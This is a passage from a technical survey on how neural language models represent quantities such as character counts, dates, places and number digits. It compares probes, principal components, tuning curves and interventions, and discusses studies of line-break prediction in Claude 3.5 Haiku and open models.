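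The same happens on the six-dimensional curve if some units read the values and others read the six coordinates. The 150 value features add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the six coordinates, so the sum of all 156 terms is twice that vector. Halving every term corrects the sum, but then the feature for 42 has a strength of 0.5, while the unit that reads it still receives 1.

Describing the network using only the exact-value features or only the graded count makes part of its computation look more complicated than it is. If we use only the exact-value features, the unit that reads the graded count appears to have 150 separate connections. If we use only the graded count, a test for 42 would take three ReLU units, although this network does it with one dot product.

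The graded count is a weighted sum of the one-hot features, just as each of the 150 value features on the curve is a weighted sum of the six coordinates. If that meant the count wasn't a separate feature, the value features wouldn't be separate either. The activation vectors alone can't show which of these sums the model uses, so researchers have to find out which directions the later layers read.

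## Quantities found along a single direction

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each one. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. One number in the list was a line-length counter, which started high on each new line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Another grew as code became more deeply indented.

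These networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with memory cells. Each cell $c$ follows the rule

$$c_t = f\,c_{t-1} + i\,g,$$

where $f$ and $i$ are gates between 0 and 1, and $g$ lies between −1 and 1. If the network keeps $f$ and $i$ at 1 and $g$ at a small constant, the cell changes by the same amount with every character. Each cell has its own gates, so a counter fits naturally into one cell. The residual stream of a transformer has no such special axes. Karpathy and colleagues found the counter by looking at the cell's activity, which doesn't show whether the network used it to predict line breaks.

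Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, tested counting by training networks to recognize strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. An LSTM with ten cells, trained on up to 100 of each letter, was reliable up to 256. Specific cells counted up for each a and down for each b, but the two steps weren't exactly the same size. Beyond 256, the network began to accept strings with one b too many. If that happens when the accumulated error reaches half a step, the step sizes differ by about 0.2%.

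A GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, did worse. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so its state values can't leave that range. It wrongly accepted strings with one extra b from 39 a's upwards, well within its training range. It classified 87% of random test strings correctly, compared with 100% for the LSTM. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs. The GRU's fixed range resembles the limit that layer normalisation puts on transformers.

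### Dates and places in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran inputs including the names of 37,539 historical figures and 39,585 places through Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict the year of death or the latitude and longitude from the activation vector at the last token of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes had an $R^2$ of 0.84 for years of death and 0.91 for places on names left out of training. For places within New York City, the $R^2$ was only 0.36.

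They also tried nonlinear probes with 256 ReLU units, which did hardly any better. They took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The comparison supports only the second claim. A linear probe can also decode a value perfectly from a one-hot code, so a nonlinear probe couldn't do better there either.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a version of this objection themselves. If the model has a separate feature for each country, a probe can weight each feature by that country's latitude and put every city at the centre of its country. To check, they trained probes with one country or one century left out. For each name, they measured error as the share of names whose predictions landed closer to its true location or date than its own prediction did, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for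 that country from 0.071 to 0.164 on average, while leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

These errors are far smaller than guessing would give, so the probe isn't just memorising a number for each country or century. But Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, because the model might have features for larger regions or longer periods. For nearly every century they left out, the training data also included earlier and later centuries, so overlapping bins for historical eras would probably pass the test too. They guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones, which is closer to overlapping bins than to a scalar code.

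Newer results make coarse features more plausible. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings such as word2vec. The average of the vectors for the words in a name predicted years of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42–0.57 and coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles predicted years of death as well as Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model.

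Llama 2 beat the word vectors mostly by putting people in the right century and places in the right country. Within a century or a country, everything Barenholtz tested ordered people and places poorly. Features for eras and countries would give this result, but so would a single graded feature with about a century of noise.

One experiment shows that a graded number affects the output. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose input correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held the neuron's activation at different values on prompts ending in "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed.

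### Moving the answer along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui tested this more systematically. For each of six properties, such as birth year, population and elevation, they collected activation vectors for 1,000 well-known people or places. They used partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that finds directions along which the activations vary with the model's answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Two or three directions were generally enough to reach 80% of the best score, and two to six were enough to reach 95%.

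They then added multiples of a single direction to the activation vectors and recorded the answers. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the model correctly answers 1902. Moving along the fifth direction the regression had found gave answers from 1880 to 2012, mostly in the right order. Moving one way along the first direction raised the answer to 1941, but moving the opposite way lowered it to 1619 and then raised it again to 1888.

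Heinzerling and Inui repeated this for 100 new people or places per property. The average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The correlation for elevation was high even though their regression predicted elevation worst, with an $R^2$ of 0.43, so how well a direction predicts a quantity is a poor guide to how well it controls the answer.

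Longitude fits poorly on a single direction, since 180° east and 180° west are the same place. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that text-embedding models seem to represent longitude nonlinearly, although they have a direction for time. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report evidence from probes and interventions that language models represent the positions of objects linearly.

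The edits also affected other properties. Moving along a birth-year direction changed answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. The properties may share a general direction for small and large numbers, but some are also related in the world, since people born later tend to die later.

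The size of the answers was harder to control than their order. For the German town of Zittau, the model's unedited answer was 40,000 inhabitants. Edits in one direction raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world.

Heinzerling and Inui conclude that these properties occupy a few dimensions, but more than one. Their regression doesn't quite establish this. If birth year lies on one direction $u$, but unrelated features also have components along $u$, the regression needs more directions to estimate those features and subtract them. The number of directions in the regression is therefore an upper limit on how many the model uses for the quantity.

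### A linear or logarithmic scale

The values on a line can be unevenly spaced. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compares the positions of numbers near successive powers of ten and measures the factor by which the steps between them grow. This factor would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale. Along the direction with the most variation, it was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models, so the scale was roughly logarithmic. Along directions chosen with partial least squares (PLS) to follow the plain value of the number, it ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. The measured scale depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction.

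Powers of ten also have a confounder, because their logarithm rises in step with their number of digits. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Llama 2 7B, the letter strings were much less well ordered than the numbers. In Pythia 2.8B, they were almost as well ordered, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.94 for the numbers, and had nearly the same growth factor, so Pythia's apparent logarithmic scale may simply reflect length.

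Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between models' representations of every pair of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. The number of digits had a separate but smaller effect. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and for durations and lengths.

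Cacioli argues that linear probes succeed even when the scale is logarithmic because such a scale is nearly straight over short ranges. This doesn't fully explain their success over long ranges. If the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 lay on a single logarithmic direction, the best linear readout of their plain values would have an $R^2$ of only 0.76. A probe with thousands of weights can do better by using other directions.

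A probe can fit perfectly even when there is nothing to find. Cacioli trained a probe on the 26 numbers, each represented in 4,096 dimensions, and got a perfect $R^2$ at every layer. Using 26 random vectors would give the same result. Researchers also choose the scale that a probe is trained to predict. For example, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains its probes on the logarithm of each number. The distances between the model's representations of numbers are better evidence about the scale, and they favour a logarithmic one.

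### From an accurate probe to a scalar code

An accurate linear probe doesn't prove that a model stores a quantity as a scalar. The value must also affect the activation vector only along a single direction, and that direction must be a feature of the model rather than a weighted sum of other features that was formed when the probe was trained. If the claim is that the model uses the scalar, later layers must also read it.

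An accurate probe doesn't support any of these premises. A probe scores perfectly on a one-hot code, and it scores about the same on a half circle as on the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a helix, a probe can recover the exact value from the position along the axis, even if the model also uses the position around the axis.

A linear probe needs more dimensions to read a value from a closed curve made of sine waves. It gets an $R^2$ of 0.83 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and 0.94 with every frequency from 1 to 10. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error keeps shrinking as more waves are added. They also decoded years from word embeddings that lie on an open curve of this kind, which may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could decode dates so well.

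Other measurements can distinguish the encodings. The table gives their results for 150 values without noise. The helix has a radius of 1, makes a turn every ten values, and runs from −1 to 1 along its axis. The last column is for a probe trained on values from 1 to 100 with a very weak penalty on large weights.

| Code | Probe's $R^2$ on all values | Variance in the largest component | Distance from 42 to 142, divided by distance from 42 to 43 | Probe's prediction for 140 |
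|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1 | 100% | 100 | 140 |
| Helix | 1 | 38% | 2.2 | 140 |
| Thermometer | 1 | 61% | 10 | 100 |
| Curve with frequencies 1, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 17% | 16 | about 10 |
| One-hot | 1 | 0.7% | 1 | 50.5 |

### The spectrum of the averages

Researchers get the second measurement in the table by averaging the activation vectors for each value and calculating how much of the variation among the averages lies along each principal component. A scalar code needs only one component, while a one-hot code spreads the variation evenly over 149.

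Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, did this for several quantities in three small models. For the nesting depth of brackets, the largest component held more than 90% of the variation, as expected for a scalar. But in Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly different. A yes-or-no feature for being outside all brackets would also concentrate the variation in one component. For the order of magnitude of numbers, the largest component held only 40–62%, and it took four or five components to reach 90%.

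Averages also hide how individual tokens vary, as Bassi and Tomar point out. Suppose the values lie on an arc that bends left in prose and right in code. If both kinds of text are equally common, the averages lie on a straight line, although no single token does. Averages can also reflect other properties that change with the value. People born in 1700 have different names and occupations from people born in 1950, so their average activation vectors would differ even if the model had no feature for birth year.

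### Distances and similarities between values

On a straight line, such as a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 100 is the sum of the distances from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100. On a curve, it is shorter than that sum, and in a one-hot code all three distances are the same. The similarity matrix of a one-hot code is zero everywhere except on the diagonal. A curve produces a band of high similarity along the diagonal, sometimes with ringing further away, and a helix adds stripes at multiples of its period from the diagonal.

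Many studies summarise these matrices with a rank correlation, which discards most of this information. If values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the distances between them have the same order on a straight line, on a half circle and in a thermometer code. Cacioli therefore claims only that the distances are logarithmic, not that the model stores a scalar logarithm.

Averages over a few sentences still contain noise, which lengthens short distances proportionally more than long ones. This can make a scalar look more like a one-hot code.

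### Values left out of training

Holding out some tokens tests whether a probe works on new text, but the same values still appear in the training data. To tell the encodings apart, researchers have to hold out entire values. As the table shows, a probe trained on 1 to 100 reads 140 correctly from a scalar or a helix. On a thermometer code, it predicts 100 for anything higher, because the features for higher values were never active in training. On a one-hot code, it predicts the average of its training values for every new value.

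The result of testing a probe on values left out of its training data depends on which values are missing. If they are in the middle of the range, such as 61 to 90, a probe on a thermometer code predicts them perfectly, as if it were reading a scalar. If they are at the end of the range, a probe on a real scalar can fail the test because the scalar's scale is uneven. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the probe predicts about 87 when the true value is 140.

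### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the average activity of a neuron or latent against the value. A ReLU neuron that reads a scalar directly has a ramp for a tuning curve. A detector for one feature of a one-hot code has a single sharp peak, and a detector for a stretch of a curve has a broader peak. In each layer they tested in two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar examined the 20 latents that varied most with a number's order of magnitude, and none had a tuning curve that only rose or only fell.

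However, a neuron's tuning curve depends on its weights as well as on how its input represents the quantity. Three ReLU units can turn a scalar into a peaked response, and a neuron whose weights increase steadily across one-hot features responds more strongly as the value rises. The time neuron in Llama 2 might therefore take a graded date feature as input, or it might add up features for different periods.

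### Interventions along the line and in the whole subspace

Interventions can show what later layers respond to. If the network encodes the quantity as a scalar, moving the activation vector along the probe's direction should change the output as much as replacing everything in the quantity's subspace. With other encodings, the two interventions can have very different effects.

In the one-hot code for 150 character counts, the perfect probe has weights from 1 to 150. To raise its output from 42 to 142 along the probe's direction, we add $100\,w / (w \cdot w)$ to the activation vector. The feature for 42 rises from 1 to 1.004, and the feature for 142 rises from 0 to 0.012. The probe now outputs 142, but any later unit that depends on a particular feature still receives almost the same input as it would for 42. Replacing the activations in the whole subspace with those for 142 would switch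 off the feature for 42 and switch on the one for 142.

If moving activations along the line has no effect, the quantity may still be a scalar that later layers don't use. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli moved activations along a probe's direction while the model compared two quantities. In an early layer, this changed the model's choices about four times as much as moving along random directions, though by only 2.8 percentage points. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was 1.2 times that of random directions. That layer may represent size in a way that one direction doesn't capture, or the model may already have made the comparison.

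Replacing the whole subspace has weaknesses too. It can bring in other information that lies in the same directions, or activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. What researchers measure afterwards also matters. Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions for each quantity and found that probes became much less accurate, but they didn't test whether the models' output changed.

Heinzerling and Inui suspect that their edits along single directions were too simple and that editing several dimensions at once would give more precise control. One could test this by replacing Popper's birth-year coordinates with those of someone born in 1950, first along one direction and then in the whole subspace. If the model answers 1950 only in the second case, it uses more than that one direction.

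## Character counts and other positions in text

Researchers can run such tests more easily on a character count than on a birth year, because they can wrap any text at any width and know the right count at every token. Gurnee and colleagues tested 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at each one Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

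### Ten latents and six dimensions

The researchers first looked for the count in a dictionary with 10 million latents. They averaged each latent's activity at every count and found ten whose average activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two or three latents are active at a time. At the end of the 42-character line, one active latent covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. These limits are approximate, so the second latent can be active slightly below 45. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the latents distinguish short lines more finely than long ones.

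On their own, the ten latents look like a code of overlapping bins. To see the underlying geometry, the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each of the 150 counts in an early layer. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages. In a one-hot code, where each count has its own perpendicular direction, the first six would explain only 4%. In the first three components, the averages follow a twisting curve resembling a helix. The curve is also close to a set of Fourier features, since sines and cosines of the count explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

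The bins and the curve describe the same thing here. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation vectors from the ten latents alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's own direction. The count is still approximate at this stage, with a typical probe error of 5 characters.

Two interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Setting the main components to zero in one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then edited the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens. Making this edit only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

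This shows that six dimensions are enough, but showing that one is too few would require a matching edit along a single direction. The way later layers use the curve is better evidence for it.

### Matching the count with the width

At each line-break token, the model represents the width of the line that just ended as a position on a second curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. The researchers passed their probes for all 150 counts and all 150 widths through the two linear maps that such a head applies before taking the dot product. Afterwards, each count lined up best with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer didn't align them this way.

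The slow circle from the earlier section shows why this works at any width. There, each character is a step of 2.4°. If the head turns the count $c$ forward by 12°, its score for a width $k$ is

$$\cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (k - c - 5)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. For a width of 50, the peak comes at a count of 45, and for a width of 120, it comes at 115. The real curves ring, so some distant pairs of count and width score higher than they should, but the softmax in the attention head suppresses these weaker matches.

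A single boundary head can't determine the distance to the end of the line. It copies roughly the same vector from the line break each time, scaled by its attention, so its outputs lie almost on a straight line. That attention rises and falls as the end of the line approaches, so two different distances can produce the same output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

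Two more heads in the same layer use different offsets. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs spaces the distances evenly along a curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance for the number of characters remaining. As before, removing these dimensions had a large effect only before line breaks, and substituting another distance changed the prediction in the "aluminum" example.

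### Deciding whether the next word fits

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors near the end of the model for each number of remaining characters and for each length of the next token, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in subspaces almost at right angles to each other, and each set is only moderately curved. If we add one vector from each set, a single plane separates the pairs where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

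Two straight axes would be enough for this, because a linear readout can subtract the remaining characters from the length of the next word. In the example, the result is 1 for "aluminum", so the line should break, and −4 for "tin", which fits. So although the model uses curves to match the count and the width, its last comparison is close to subtracting one scalar from another.

On real text, the plane the researchers derived from these averages had an AUC of 0.91. This means that a random position where a break belongs has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a random position where one doesn't. Some of the errors occur because the model guesses the next word wrong.

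The plane is only part of the mechanism. Some latents are active only when the next word would just barely fit, and they make a line break less likely. A single plane can't separate that narrow band of cases from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model handles words made of several tokens.

Quantities with smaller ranges generally need fewer dimensions. Six components capture 95% of the variance for counts up to 150, two capture 92% for distances below 40, and the curve for token lengths up to 15 bends only moderately near the end of the model. This fits the argument that a line becomes too crowded when it has to represent many values. An exception in the same study is the model's input vectors for tokens, where the averages for lengths from 1 to 14 form a circle with a ripple and three components capture only 70% of their variance. These averages may also reflect other differences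 between long and short tokens.

### How several heads bend a line

The recurrent networks in the previous section could add a fixed amount to one cell at every character. A transformer instead has to use attention to collect the lengths of earlier tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku divides this work among several attention heads.

Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each head at first attends only to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum number. Tokens in these texts average about four characters. For example, a head might begin to spread its attention after 4 tokens and cover at most 8. While it attends only to the line break, it writes a vector that stands for about 16 characters. Once none of its attention is on the line break, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the head writes a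 vector for about 48 characters. In between, its output moves gradually from the first vector to the second. The head also adjusts its output if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

As the line gets longer, the output of one such head stays flat, then rises along nearly one direction, then flattens again. Other heads have their ramps at other points in the line and write in other directions, so the sum of their outputs moves along one direction and then turns towards the next. If the directions were all at right angles, the sum would be a coarse thermometer code with gradual steps. The ramps are instead packed into fewer dimensions, where they form a curve.

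A single head couldn't produce a curve from straight inputs, because it only averages vectors from earlier tokens and applies one linear map to the result. Heads in the second layer take the first layer's curve as input, so their individual outputs are already curved, and they make the estimate of the count more accurate. The five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

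This account depends on the heads finding the start of the line, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether inserted characters could disrupt that. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a delimiter in records of changes to source code, as if it were a line break. The researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters into the "aluminum" example, where the model originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this probability moderately, but a few, including "@@", "||" and ">>", lowered it a lot. The drop was correlated with how far the pair drew the heads' attention away. This supports the explanation of how the heads find the start of a line, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve. It is also unclear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

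### Open models and a curve with one turn

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way, so replications have to use models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), two T-Tech researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of these models on them. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and the results for its best layer. For Gemma 3 and GPT-2, the first column gives the range across model sizes.

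| Model | Correct line breaks | $R^2$ of the linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Larger models do not always predict line breaks better. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the breaks right, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia 410M, and T-Tech suggests that the training data explain the difference. The linear probe's score is also a poor guide to performance. It is higher for Pythia 160M than for Pythia 410M, and Gemma 3 4B has one of the lowest scores although its family predicts line breaks well.

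In every model but GPT-2, three components held at least 93.9% of the variance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku needed six for 95%. So the range of a quantity doesn't determine the number of dimensions by itself. The open models may use fewer dimensions because they separate neighbouring counts less sharply, but differences between the texts could also explain the result. In T-Tech's experiment every line had the same width, so at a count of 42 about 108 characters always remained. Averages from such text can't show whether a curve represents the count, the characters remaining, or both.

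In the plane of the two largest principal components, the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B all appeared to go round once in about 155 characters. This period probably depends largely on the range of counts in the test, since it is close to the width of the test lines in all three separately trained models, and the principal components of any smooth open path tend to look like waves that fit its length. By the same measure, a thermometer code for 150 values, which contains no circle, would appear to go round once in about 184, somewhat more slowly than the three models.

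In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared individual activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B with an ideal helix with a period of 155 characters. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the vectors didn't make a second turn in the three dimensions the researchers had chosen. The "helix" is therefore an open curve with about one turn, and these results don't show that it repeats.

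### Counting down to other targets

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its two curves also appears in another model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words that end in a given word. By copying activation vectors between prompts with different target lengths, they found that the model last reads the target from the prompt at layer 18, through three attention heads. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one right at the end.

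The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a target. Llama tends to end a random string at the same length as the previous strings in the text, and it seems to store that length at the character that closes each string. In texts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, the researchers replaced the activation vectors at the closing characters with those from texts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the next string close to the shorter length.

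For target lengths from 5 to 49 characters, the heads compare vectors on two curves, one for the target length and one for the current position. In two of the three heads, each position is most similar to the target length equal to it, while in the third the peak is shifted towards longer targets. The similarities also oscillate with distance from the peak. All three heads in this model apply the same linear map to the target length, so they must differ in how they transform the current position.

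Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where these heads gave similar outputs, and found some near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes, lines of haiku and cells in text tables. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the evidence that the heads matter there is weaker. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so this is a replication in a second model but not by an independent group.

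### Training a model towards the curve

Todd and colleagues tested whether making the curve for character counts less noisy would help Llama 3.1 8B predict line breaks. For widths up to 300 characters, the model's predicted line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. They then trained a small set of additional weights in the first six layers. The training moved the average vector for each count towards its point on the ideal helix and reduced the spread around it, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the text itself, with the same number of additional weights, reduced it to 4.6.

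This looks like strong support for the helix until one compares it with the other targets they tried.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Circle without the third dimension | 8.2 |
| The count itself, along one direction | 7.9 |
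| Helix | 7.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 |

Training one direction to carry the count gives 90% of the improvement that the helix gives, and a helix in random directions gives almost half. The results show that a clearer count helps the model, but they provide little evidence about whether that count has to be on a curve.

As with the edits to birth years and elevations, the directions that best predict a quantity needn't be the ones that control the output. Todd and colleagues defined their helix with three probes, one for the count and two for its sine and cosine. Removing these three directions from the original model hardly worsened its line breaks for widths up to 150. Removing the three largest principal components of the averages raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. So the model depends much more on the principal components, but training towards an ideal helix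 in those components barely helped, with an error of 13.2.

They also copied the improved helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, but the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying the 1,024 directions (of 4,096) in which the two models differed most recovered 68% of the improvement. Training towards the helix must therefore have changed much else in the model.

The second task, month arithmetic, gave a similar result. The original model answered only 36.3% of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" correctly when the offsets ran into the nineties. The researchers placed the starting month and the offset on ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, which Llama also uses for ordinary addition. With the best settings for each method, training on questions where the month's number plus the offset is at most 24 raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared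 with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With settings chosen on a separate range of sums, both methods reached 62.8%.

The circles mattered more here than the helix did for line breaks, since accuracy was 60.5% with evenly spaced points on a line and 28.4% with random directions. But copying the cleaned-up circles into the original model again had almost no effect, giving an accuracy of 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the models differed most gave 68.9%. These directions mainly carry the sum of the month and the offset, which the training hadn't targeted. A plausible explanation is that cleaner inputs led the model to compute a cleaner sum, which later layers read from these directions.

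### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B to see whether other positions in text lie on similar curves. The third column of the table gives the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages, and the last column gives the range, across the three models, of the best probe scores on held-out tokens.

| Quantity | Values | Components | Probe score |
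|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–99.6% |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

Bracket depth and table column appeared nearly one-dimensional in the middle and later layers. The evidence for bracket depth is weak, because the probes got at least 99% of their training examples right but little more than half of the held-out ones, compared with 9% for guessing. In Gemma 2 2B, as noted earlier, the dominant component may mainly mark tokens outside all brackets. The evidence for table column is stronger because the probes can tell the columns apart, but a large first component doesn't show that the columns are evenly spaced along it.

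The order of magnitude had no clear progression along its main components. One probe in a deeper layer of Gemma 9B had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the training data but −2.92 on held-out numbers, much worse than always guessing the average. Like Cacioli's probe on 26 numbers, it had enough weights to fit chance patterns in the sample.

Qwen differs from the Gemma models on indentation and table rows. In its middle layers, the share of the largest component jumps to almost 100% for both quantities. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a collapse onto a one-dimensional curve. A single direction with very large values, unrelated to either quantity, could cause the same jump. This possibility is worth checking because the jump occurs for both quantities.

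They propose that a quantity gets a simple one-dimensional arrangement if the model can work it out from the current token. That doesn't fit bracket depth very well, because an opening bracket looks the same at every depth, so the model has to keep track of the earlier ones. A table column likewise depends on how many cells come before it. The number of values doesn't explain the pattern either, since six indentation levels take more components than nine columns.

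Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that transform these arrangements as the boundary heads do. Their "twist score" measures how much a head changes the relative distances between the averages. It reached 0.80 for indentation in Qwen and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. But a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that rotated one curve onto another would score zero. Finding such heads would require comparing two quantities, as the Claude study did with count and width. For tables, these could be the current position in a cell and the width of the cell above.

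## Number tokens and arithmetic

A model has to work out a character count, but a number such as 347 appears in the text as a token. Like any other word, it is identified by an arbitrary integer. Before training, every token has a random vector, so the vector for 347 is no more similar to the one for 348 than to the one for 912. Written numbers therefore start out in a packed one-hot code. The initial vector doesn't encode that 347 is odd, contains a 4 or is larger than 200, so the model has to learn this from how people use numbers in text.

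Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, differ in how they handle numbers. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, and GPT-2 has one for each number up to 520, while Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from language models' arithmetic mistakes. When the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, whereas noise in a scalar code would mostly cause small errors. In sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit.

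Comparisons showed the same pattern. Llama picked the larger of two numbers 94% of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97% when only in the tens digit and 92% when only in the hundreds digit. If Llama used a scalar code, 121 and 921 should be much easier to compare than 121 and 122.

For each decimal digit of numbers up to 2,000, Levy and Geva trained a probe that maps the activation vector to a point on a circle, with neighbouring digit values 36° apart. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes trained the same way for other bases were less accurate. They were right about 70% of the time in base 5, at most 16% in the other small bases, and less than 1% in base 2,000, where the whole number is a single digit.

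The failure in base 2,000 is weak evidence against a direct code for the value, because neighbouring numbers in that base are only 0.18° apart and the probes must be 200 times as precise as in base 10. Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison because they have nearly the same spacing as base 10 and need as many digits. In those bases, the probes got at most 12% right.

However, a successful circular probe doesn't prove that the digits lie on a circle, because it would also score perfectly on one-hot features, as would the linear probes discussed earlier.

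An intervention can help distinguish a circular representation of digits from ten one-hot features. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the signs of the activation vector's two coordinates on one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, so editing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. If the digits were instead represented by ten perpendicular one-hot features, the same edit would lower the old digit's feature from 1 to 0.6 and raise the new one's from 0 to 0.4, leaving the old digit's feature larger.

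The answer matched the target exactly in 10–15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for edits along a linear probe's direction. In 47–50% of cases the answer was close, meaning the edited digit was off by at most about one. Some of these close answers are due to chance, since about a fifth of all numbers up to 999 count as close when the edit is to the hundreds digit.

Other near misses may come from directions that the edit doesn't change. For example, the model might have a separate direction for odd and even numbers. Reversing the circle would change a last digit of 3 to 8, but the odd-even direction would still indicate an odd number, so 7 and 9 would fit better than 8.

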